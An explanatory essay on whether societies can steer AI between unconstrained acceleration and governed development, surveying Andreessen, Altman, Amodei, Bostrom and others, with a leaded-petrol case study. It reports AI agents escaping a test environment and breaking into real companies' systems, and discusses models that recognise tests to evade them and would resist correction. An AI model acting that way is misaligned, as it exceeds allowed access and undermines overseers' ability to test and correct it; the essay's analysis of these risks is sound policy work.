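# Techno-utopian and governed paths for AI, and whether societies can steer between them

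## The two paths and what steering means

The people who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anyone should set conditions on how it develops. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and argued that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for limits on how far machine intelligence may surpass people. He wrote, in a post reprinted by NDTV Profit (2026), that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more.

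These statements reflect two courses that a society might follow. On the *techno-utopian path*, AI develops with little constraint because supporters expect vast benefits and trust competition and further invention to fix most problems. On the *governed path*, public or shared rules set conditions on AI's pace, direction or use so that people keep control of it.

The two paths are courses of action, and few people fully favor either one. Altman still wants more powerful AI, and the company statement that accompanied his post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it imperative to keep building smarter systems. The word "shared" in the definition matters because a company that holds back alone leaves its rivals free to go ahead, so it has not put its society on the governed path. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and it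 now cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### How a frontier model is made and used

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Given a passage of text, the software uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a large amount of text, compares each prediction with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more likely. After enough of these adjustments,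 the model can continue almost any text, and doing that well requires knowledge of grammar, facts and programming languages, and a fair amount of reasoning.

Developers can score the result with a measure called perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of ten means the model does about as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, as NDTV Profit reports, and wants the industry to use it, alongside other tests, to decide when a developer has reached a threshold that demands stronger safeguards.

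All this arithmetic runs on specialised chips in data centres. *Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and it largely determines how good the models get. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models, says more than a decade of evidence supports "scaling laws", which predict that general ability rises with computing power. Lawmakers can also measure compute before anyone knows what a new model can do, which is one reason Amodei would make testing mandatory for models above a compute threshold.

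After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and by rewarding successful attempts at tasks such as writing a working program. This stage includes much of the practical work of *alignment*, which means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people intend. Behaviour is easier to check because testers can observe it, whereas they have to infer a model's aims. The company then releases the model as a chatbot or as an "agent", which can use tools such as a web browser and work through a long task with little supervision.

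One such task is writing the software that produces the next model. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better successors, which then do the same; it is "full" when no human takes part. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing says that Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026 and that each version of Claude speeds up the next. Code is only part of what goes into a model, so this is still some way short of full recursive self-improvement. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. He has said that "we may want limits" on the process, but not where they should lie.

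### Pace, direction and control

The two paths differ in three separate ways: how fast AI advances, what kind of AI developers build, and who controls it. People often argue about the paths as if they differed only in speed.

Pace is the simplest thing to steer. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The delay may make the model safer, but the same company will still train it for much the same purposes. A society can also let laboratories advance quickly while adopting their results slowly. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports Amodei's argument that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.

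Direction concerns what the compute is used for. In the same post, Amodei welcomed systems that drive cars, design cancer drugs and write software unaided, but singled out AI that develops its own successors as a particular danger. A society could pursue self-driving cars and AI-designed drugs at full speed while refusing self-building systems, at least for a while. Calling that society "for" or "against" fast AI would not describe its choice.

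Control of AI raises two easily confused questions: which people are in charge, and whether people remain in charge at all. On the first, Altman said in August 2026 that he feared a handful of companies or individuals would end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Slower progress would not by itself prevent this, because a monopoly can also develop AI slowly. The heads of the big AI companies clashed over the second question in late November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Amodei called it absurd to claim that he favors stepping aside and wrote that AI should stay subject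 to "legitimate democratic processes".

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, makes a useful distinction in that quarrel between machines governing people and machines doing more of the work, analysis and decision-making that people do now. The distinction is clear in extreme cases but less so in intermediate ones. According to The Straits Times, Amodei had told The New York Times in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. By Castro's distinction, a hospital that lets software choose treatments has handed over work. If no doctor can tell any longer when the software is wrong, the hospital has arguably handed over some control as well.

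Pace, direction and control can also conflict. OpenAI says commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If that is right, a licence that only two or three rich firms can afford would slow frontier AI development and leave fewer firms in control of it. Someone who favours the governed path for the sake of control would then have to decide how much concentration to accept for a slower pace.

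### What people hope for and what they want done

People labeled "techno-utopian" for expecting marvels from AI may still want it regulated, and Amodei is the clearest example. He expects AI that does most mental work far better than people, very fast economic growth and treatments for diseases that are now untreatable. He also wants a regulator that can block the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. In the fields that AI will speed up, above all medicine, he worries more that existing rules will hold back the benefits, and he asks drug regulators to move faster. Because he favors strict rules for AI itself but lenient ones for much of what it produces, his position doesn't fit on a single scale from "free" to "regulated."

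Andreessen writes "We are not Utopians" in his manifesto, under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and he has a fair case, because Andreessen holds that more technology can solve every material problem. But people can oppose broad controls without believing in utopia. Amodei himself grants the force of an argument, going back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet could hold that view.

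Some critics, many of them academics, reject the grand expectations on both sides. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, they dismissed both the hopes and the fears as "AI hype" and urged action against present harms such as bias, misinformation and economic dislocation. They may well want rules for the systems that people use today.

Finally, some people think societies have no real choice between the paths. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology follows its own course and that deliberate choice changes it little, so a government could not pick a path for AI. Andreessen is an accelerationist but not a determinist in this sense. He closes the manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is open and "not predetermined". He also wants people to push technology forward deliberately to *ensure* that Ray Kurzweil's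 "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that technological advances feed on themselves, comes true, which implies that the law depends on human effort.

### Steering and its three conditions

*Steering* means deliberately changing the pace, direction or control of a technology from what it would otherwise have been. A government that speeds AI up is steering as much as one that slows it down. A slump in investment that happens to delay new models is not steering, because nobody intended the delay. A law that orders companies to do what they were going to do anyway is not steering either, because it changes nothing.

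Steering between the two paths can mean choosing one of them or holding a middle course. A society that chooses one path decides once and then has to live with the decision. Holding a middle course takes continual correction, which requires fresh information and working controls throughout. Altman's proposal is a middle course in this sense, because its limits would rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow. Holding a middle course is harder for institutions than making a single choice, and a society might manage one but not the other.

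Either way, a society must see where the technology is heading in time to act, agree on a change, and make that change hold against those who gain by ignoring it. This three-step ordering is this report's own, not an established theory, and it helps distinguish superficially similar failures.

The history of lead in petrol shows all three at work. Fuel makers began adding a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, to petrol in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. The dangers appeared almost at once. The compound poisoned a group of workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, and five of them died, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that in April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would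 be in nearly universal use before the government recognised the danger. An official at UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, has since called leaded petrol a mistake from the start, "even if people may not have known it at the time". Some people did know, but a warning from one professor does not mean that society as a whole foresaw the harm.

The US Public Health Service held a hearing that May. The companies treated the deaths as a refinery safety problem and argued that the additive was too dilute in petrol to harm the public. After a brief pause, they resumed production, and they then staved off US limits on the additive for about fifty years. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* attributes much of that success to the industry being the main funder of research on lead and health and relying on the scientists it paid to interpret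 the findings. So the companies that blocked agreement also made it harder for everyone else to judge the danger. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year.

Rules on leaded petrol worked once they came. The US Environmental Protection Agency required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. The lead in an average gallon of leaded petrol fell from about 2.2 grams before 1970 to 1.0 gram in 1981 and under 0.1 gram in 1987, and *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* found a steep drop in people's exposure over the same era. Energy Voice dates the American phase-out from 1986 to 1996, which leaves out the earlier steps. But American rules bound only American sellers, and by UNEP's count 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. The last of them, Algeria, switched in July 2021, ninety-six years after Henderson's speech.

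Leaded petrol was in some ways an easy case. Refiners could make higher-octane fuel instead of adding lead, and no government had much reason to fear a rival that kept using leaded fuel. The product also changed little, so a rule written in the 1970s still worked for petrol in 2021. AI models, by Amodei's account, went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in four years, and Congress can take about four years to pass a law.

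## The case for developing AI with few constraints

AI changes faster than Congress legislates. Some people conclude that lawmakers should start sooner, while others want them to mostly leave AI alone because competing companies adapt faster than any legislature can. Supporters of the second view wrote its main texts between 2022 and 2025, and in 2026 the heads of Nvidia and Meta argued for much the same policy.

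### The promise of abundance

Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known statement of the case in October 2023. *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (Farrell, 2023) counts the words "we believe" 113 times in it and calls it a creed more than a political manifesto. It does contain arguments, though. Andreessen expects AI to be a "universal problem solver", and he wants cheap intelligence and cheap energy to reinforce each other until physical goods cost no more than pencils. He thinks the human population could then grow to 50 billion or more. His firm still promotes these views. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026), a podcast about them. The firm makes its money by investing in technology companies, many of which would gain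 from lighter rules.

Andreessen's reading list opens with two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Both belong to founders of *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that "Beff Jezos" introduced it on Twitter in May 2022. *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024) identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who also founded the AI start-up Extropic. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), he recalled that the founders bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

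Verdon's reasoning is stranger than Andreessen's. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from a hypothesis in physics that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and dissipate more energy. Verdon takes life to be one such form and intelligence to be a faster version of the same process. He sees companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and so considers capitalism a kind of intelligence. He concludes that people should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe".

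A reader replied under the post with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. This is a good reply, because even if physics favours some outcome, people still need a separate reason to want it.

Verdon also writes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets pro-human because, in his view, the machines work for us. They want roughly the same policy for different beneficiaries, so a reader who shares Andreessen's hopes for human welfare doesn't yet have a reason to accept Verdon's goals.

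Altman's June essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) gives the most detailed picture of the abundance. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. AI might do a decade's research in a year or even a month, robots would build more robots, and the cost of intelligence would fall close to the cost of electricity. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he thought the world would get rich quickly enough to consider social policies it could never afford before.

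He had made the economic argument that February, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the spending by the same factor. But he also claimed that the economic value of intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If both claims hold, value eventually outgrows spending, and investors have reason to keep going despite the rising expense. The argument depends mostly on the claim about value, which is much harder to measure than the price of running a model.

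Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it won't be. Even a pro-growth writer, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Altman's essay did support some constraints, however. He listed good governance among the requirements for abundance, and he wanted developers to solve alignment before spreading superintelligence widely.

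Altman has since moved towards the governed path, though not steadily. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported an earlier note in which he and two OpenAI co-founders asked for an international body to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In November 2025, five months after "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. By September 2026 Altman was telling the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*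 reports.

The biggest change concerns alignment. In 2025 Altman planned to solve it and then let abundance follow. In a November 2026 statement quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI said that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would no longer be enough to justify going ahead.

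### Growth and invention

Andreessen's most general argument starts from the claim that economies grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth. He also holds that growth is what makes people better off, so a society that slows technology leaves its members worse off than they could have been. His evidence includes vaccines, electric lighting and the Green Revolution, which spread high-yield crops through poor countries in the twentieth century.

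Invention has plainly made people richer, but Andreessen's own examples don't support the further claim that rules on invention make people poorer very well. Regulators license vaccines before doctors may give them to the public. Governments backed the Green Revolution with subsidies and irrigation. Americans kept driving after regulators phased lead out of petrol. None of this proves that the rules caused the gains, and some rules surely do more harm than good. Andreessen thinks nuclear power is the main example of that harm. He blames the *precautionary principle* for preventing its large-scale use. This is roughly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He may be right about reactors, but the rule on petrol was a good one, which is a reason to judge each rule separately.

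He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while everyone else gets the rest. This is a strong reason to want more invention, and also to expect markets to underinvest in it, since inventors ignore most of the benefit when they decide how much to spend. If they bear a similarly small part of the harm, they will spend too little on safety too.

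Andreessen also claims that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good the machines become. *Comparative advantage* is David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because doing one task takes time away from more valuable ones. Suppose that an AI system can draft 100 contracts an hour and a lawyer can draft one. If the system could earn $5,000 an hour designing drugs instead, each contract it drafts costs $50 in lost earnings, so it makes sense to hire the lawyer for anything less than $50 a contract. Now suppose that chips become so plentiful that an hour of the system's time is worth only $50. Each contract then costs 50 cents, and the lawyer can find work only by charging less than that.

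Ricardo's principle holds in both cases, but the lawyer earns a wage worth having only in the first. The scarcity of AI protects the lawyer, and Altman expected that scarcity to end. Andreessen could answer that other prices will fall too, so a tiny wage will buy a lot. That seems plausible for manufactured goods but much less so for land.

### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen thinks AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. If so, the sooner it arrives, the more people it saves. He argues that anyone who slows it down is therefore responsible for the people who die waiting, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". He concludes that any slowing of AI is wrong.

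The argument for speed works well for a technology that people already know to be safe. When a regulator delays a proven vaccine for a year, people die whom it could have saved. With frontier models, faster development brings any harms sooner as well as any cures. Altman made a similar point in 2025, warning that a small misalignment could do great harm once hundreds of millions of people rely on a system.

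The events of 2026 make it hard to assume that current systems are safe enough. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had escaped a testing environment and infiltrated a website. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*, though Google said the model stopped once it recognised the systems were real. These incidents are far less serious than mass death, but they show developers failing to contain systems they had meant to contain.

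Andreessen's standard of blame also applies to people on his own side. If preventing a life-saving model from existing is murder, then skipping a safety test that would have prevented deaths seems to be murder too. If both kinds of death count, the argument depends on how many people would die because of a delay and how many the delay would save by making disaster less likely. Andreessen estimates neither.

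Slowing frontier development would not necessarily slow medicine, because hospitals can keep using existing models while a developer postpones the next one. Speeding up drug trials might save more lives soon than releasing a more capable chatbot six weeks earlier.

### What regulators cannot know

The most respectable forerunner of this case is Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on knowledge. Hayek wrote about what people know of their own time and place, such as which machine is idle, which customer can wait, and what someone would give up to get something else. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* stresses that much of this knowledge comes only from experience, unlike scientific knowledge that others can look up. No central office can collect it, but prices can put it to use. When the price of computing rises, a film studio that can wait postpones its rendering while a hospital that can't wait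 keeps buying, without anyone having to rank the two.

People who apply this argument to AI claim that good decisions about what to build and use depend on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which markets can gather but regulators cannot. They conclude that buyers and sellers should keep making the decisions about AI.

Verdon also appeals to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which links the improvement of a population to the variety within it. To derive a simple version, let each kind of firm *i* have a share *pᵢ* of the economy and a fixed growth rate *fᵢ*, and let *F* be the average growth rate, the sum of all the *pᵢfᵢ*. Each kind's share changes at the rate *pᵢ(fᵢ − F)*, so kinds that grow faster than average gain share. The average therefore rises at a rate equal to the sum of *pᵢ(fᵢ − F)fᵢ*, which is the variance of the growth rates.

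If half the economy grows at 10% a year and the other half at zero, average growth is 5% and initially rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year. If every firm grows at 5%, the average stays at 5%. Verdon objects to heavy regulation because it makes firms more alike, which he thinks slows the rise in average growth.

But growth is what rises in this calculation, and a firm can grow faster by pushing its costs onto other people. The makers of leaded petrol did well for decades. Selection among firms would have favoured them over a rival that paid more for a clean fuel, so variety would have helped the harmful product spread.

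Hayek's argument applies to some rules far more than others. Acemoglu (2023) reads it as a call for decentralisation in general and observes that it served for decades as a basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation. But Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a state could ban certain poisonous substances without undermining competition. An official who decides which AI products a country should build needs to know what millions of people want, while one who requires a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs mainly scientific knowledge. Hayek's argument applies again when the second official has to decide how much danger to accept, because that depends partly on what users would lose from a restriction, and the developer usually knows the model much better than the official does.

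### Whether customers punish unsafe AI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that the market already does the regulator's job. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* quotes him as saying, "We don't need any new laws." He told companies not to release a product if they doubted its safety, and to pause and fix the problem if development got out of control. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidias Huang diverges with CEOs of Anthropic, OpenAI on AI safety* (2026). Huang sees safety as largely an engineering problem. He wants the industry to develop monitoring technology faster, and he says that AI will do the monitoring.

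Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown in the same week. He argued that laboratories that neglect alignment will lose customers, because people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, and that companies are also liable for harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety, without asking rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg also backed independent evaluators and said that Meta would devote most of its computing to products instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He had earlier warned that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could help foreign rivals, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*.

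Customers will probably punish an agent that deletes their files, but they have much less reason to punish one that serves them well by harming somebody else. A fraudster, for example, wants an agent that follows instructions perfectly. Economists call harm to third parties an *externality*, and prices tend to leave it out because the people harmed have no part in the sale. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Google, moreover, the models did their damage during testing, before any customer had the product.

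Liability is a better answer, since it lets victims make the developer pay for the harm, but it weakens when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. For example, a precaution that cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $2 billion to society. A company that could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt would save only $200 million in expected damages, so it would refuse to spend $1 billion on the precaution even though the public would gain. Courts also tend to act after the damage, which is little use when the harm is irreversible.

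Besides relying on customers, Huang has said that he would stop supplying chips to a developer of unsafe AI after talking with the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, so its refusal might stop a company more surely than many laws could, but the decision would rest with one executive whose company earns more as others build more AI. Huang conceded that there is "a limit to the judgment" Nvidia applies to its customers' use of a general-purpose technology, which is close to Hayek's point about regulators.

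### Who gains power from rules

One argument against regulating AI is that it concentrates power in the state and the leading firms, and that this concentration may be more dangerous than the technology. Any rule strong enough to stop a company gives that power to whoever enforces it, and large firms can influence rule-makers and afford lawyers more easily than small ones. Andreessen lists "statism" and "regulatory capture" among his enemies. Verdon adds that top-down control is fragile because the whole system depends on the people at the top staying honest.

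Smaller AI companies made the commercial part of this argument in September 2026, after Anthropic and its rivals endorsed a slower pace. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the lead of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, urged scepticism towards any company that asks for regulation protecting its own market position. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down.

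How far the complaint holds depends on what a freeze forbids. Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone stops work, it stays six months behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If a rule only forbids going beyond today's best models, the institute can keep working and might catch up in about six months, erasing the leaders' advantage.

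Amodei prefers something closer to the second version, a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without suitable safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller firms could catch up to the threshold, but to go beyond it they would have to pay for the safeguards out of much smaller revenues. Frosst's list of advantages also describes a market that became concentrated before any freeze, so leaving AI alone would not necessarily spread power more widely.

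*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry, or its leading firms, shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". Critics gained some support for this charge in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Anthropic went public the following month and raised $81.3 billion, so its shareholders now have a large financial stake in what any such law says.

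They could also lose from it. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic's own models, let states set stricter rules and leave the company liable for damages even if it complied. His critics have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips, Andreessen's firm and Verdon have technology businesses, and Cohere and Perplexity compete with the companies that a slowdown might protect. These interests are good reasons to check the arguments closely, but they don't prove which arguments are wrong.

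According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok has answered the charge against Anthropic by arguing that companies usually gain this kind of influence over years and mostly behind closed doors. The debate over AI, he says, is taking place in public, before people who are already wary of the industry. His reply describes the public debate better than it describes how the rules are drafted. The public saw Anthropic's bill because somebody leaked it, and Amodei would leave the exact thresholds to an agency. Once newspapers lose interest, the companies the agency supervises may be among the few still reading its drafts.

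## The case for governing AI's development

Someone can accept that big companies bend regulators to their own ends and still think some technologies are too dangerous to leave to whoever builds them first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument for this view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though AI plays only a small part in his argument.

### The urn of inventions

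Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. Once a ball is drawn, people can't put it back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

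One bad draw can therefore be enough. Suppose that one invention in a thousand is a black ball. The chance of avoiding every black ball over *n* draws is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% after 1,000 draws and less than 1% after 5,000. A civilisation could benefit from invention for centuries and still be heading for disaster. This calculation assumes blind draws, though, and Bostrom grants that inventors often have some idea of what they are looking for.

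Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could build. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons. He imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty.

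Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people leave what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present world order, in which states can't watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime in advance, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely in this condition. Many act mainly out of self-interest, and a few would wreck civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

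The argument therefore depends on three premises: the urn contains a black ball, people keep drawing, and nobody can reliably prevent the ball's destructive use. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He rejects ending all invention as unrealistic and ruinous, which leaves changing the default condition described in the third premise.

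Cheap bombs are only one way for this to go wrong. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. Millions of people might each profit from doing slight harm that adds up to catastrophe, as carbon emissions would if the climate were much more sensitive. Scientists might also miscalculate. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Their predecessors had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with the first-strike weapon, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a rival who takes more risks.

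Bostrom thinks having fewer murderous people in a society would do surprisingly little to protect it from the cheap bomb. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one willing user or a million to devastate civilisation. That range spans six tenfold steps, and halving the number of willing users covers only 0.3 of a step. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the steps, this lowers the risk by about five percentage points. If the range spanned three steps, the risk would fall by about ten points.

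Bostrom concludes that general protection would take extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the feed, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. States might have to build it before anyone invents the weapon, because they could have only hours or days of warning. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason to build such a system, to be weighed against others, and accepts that it could make tyranny easier.

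Frontier AI doesn't yet call for surveillance this broad. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, so inspectors could learn a lot by watching data centres and chip sales, without monitoring people's homes. In that respect AI is more like enriched uranium than glass, at least until someone finds a much cheaper way to train it. Bostrom also suggests starting with narrow measures of this kind, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order.

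### Stop until someone shows that it is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence is about as dangerous as a technology can be. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody can work out a system's aims from its weights. Many different aims could produce good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception.

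A system far more capable than people, with aims even somewhat different from theirs, would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to succeed. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt development of such systems, and suggest monitoring anyone who holds more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

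The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. People can sign it without believing that disaster is likely, if they think developers should have to make their case first. The second condition would let the public block development even if scientists judged it safe. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed outlawing superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

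In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in charge once superintelligence exists. He also thinks the alternatives to handing over control are either worse or too unstable to last. He therefore favors not building superintelligence, the only plan he knows of that avoids these outcomes.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, explains why they disagreed over whether to stop development or to test each model and approve the safe ones. Testing works if it reliably identifies dangerous models. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, the regulator will approve it. If a model could do harm from inside the laboratory, even a perfect test comes too late. People who expect either problem see little value in a regulator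 and tend to favour a total stop.

Amodei disputes the premise about aims. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that pessimists tacitly assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, and that developers don't see this in practice. One reader, in the discussion under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, replied that pessimists argue for this conclusion rather than assume it. Today's models do seem less single-minded than the superintelligence pessimists imagine, but that is limited evidence about systems that don't exist yet. By September, Amodei himself was describing a group of OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective".

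### Continue at a pace that safety can match

Amodei has nonetheless come to favour stricter rules as the risks have become clearer. In 2023 and 2024 he doubted that anyone knew enough to write good rules, and Anthropic mostly pressed for transparency. The company had run into this problem with its own voluntary policies. With a fixed list of requirements, he says, 95% of the effort is likely to go on items that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

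In June 2026 Amodei decided that the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, which he wants to model on aircraft safety. People depend on airliners, but a manufacturer's mistake can kill hundreds, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design before it carries passengers and can ground it later. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or withdraw a model that failed. He thinks the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear material than for aircraft, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

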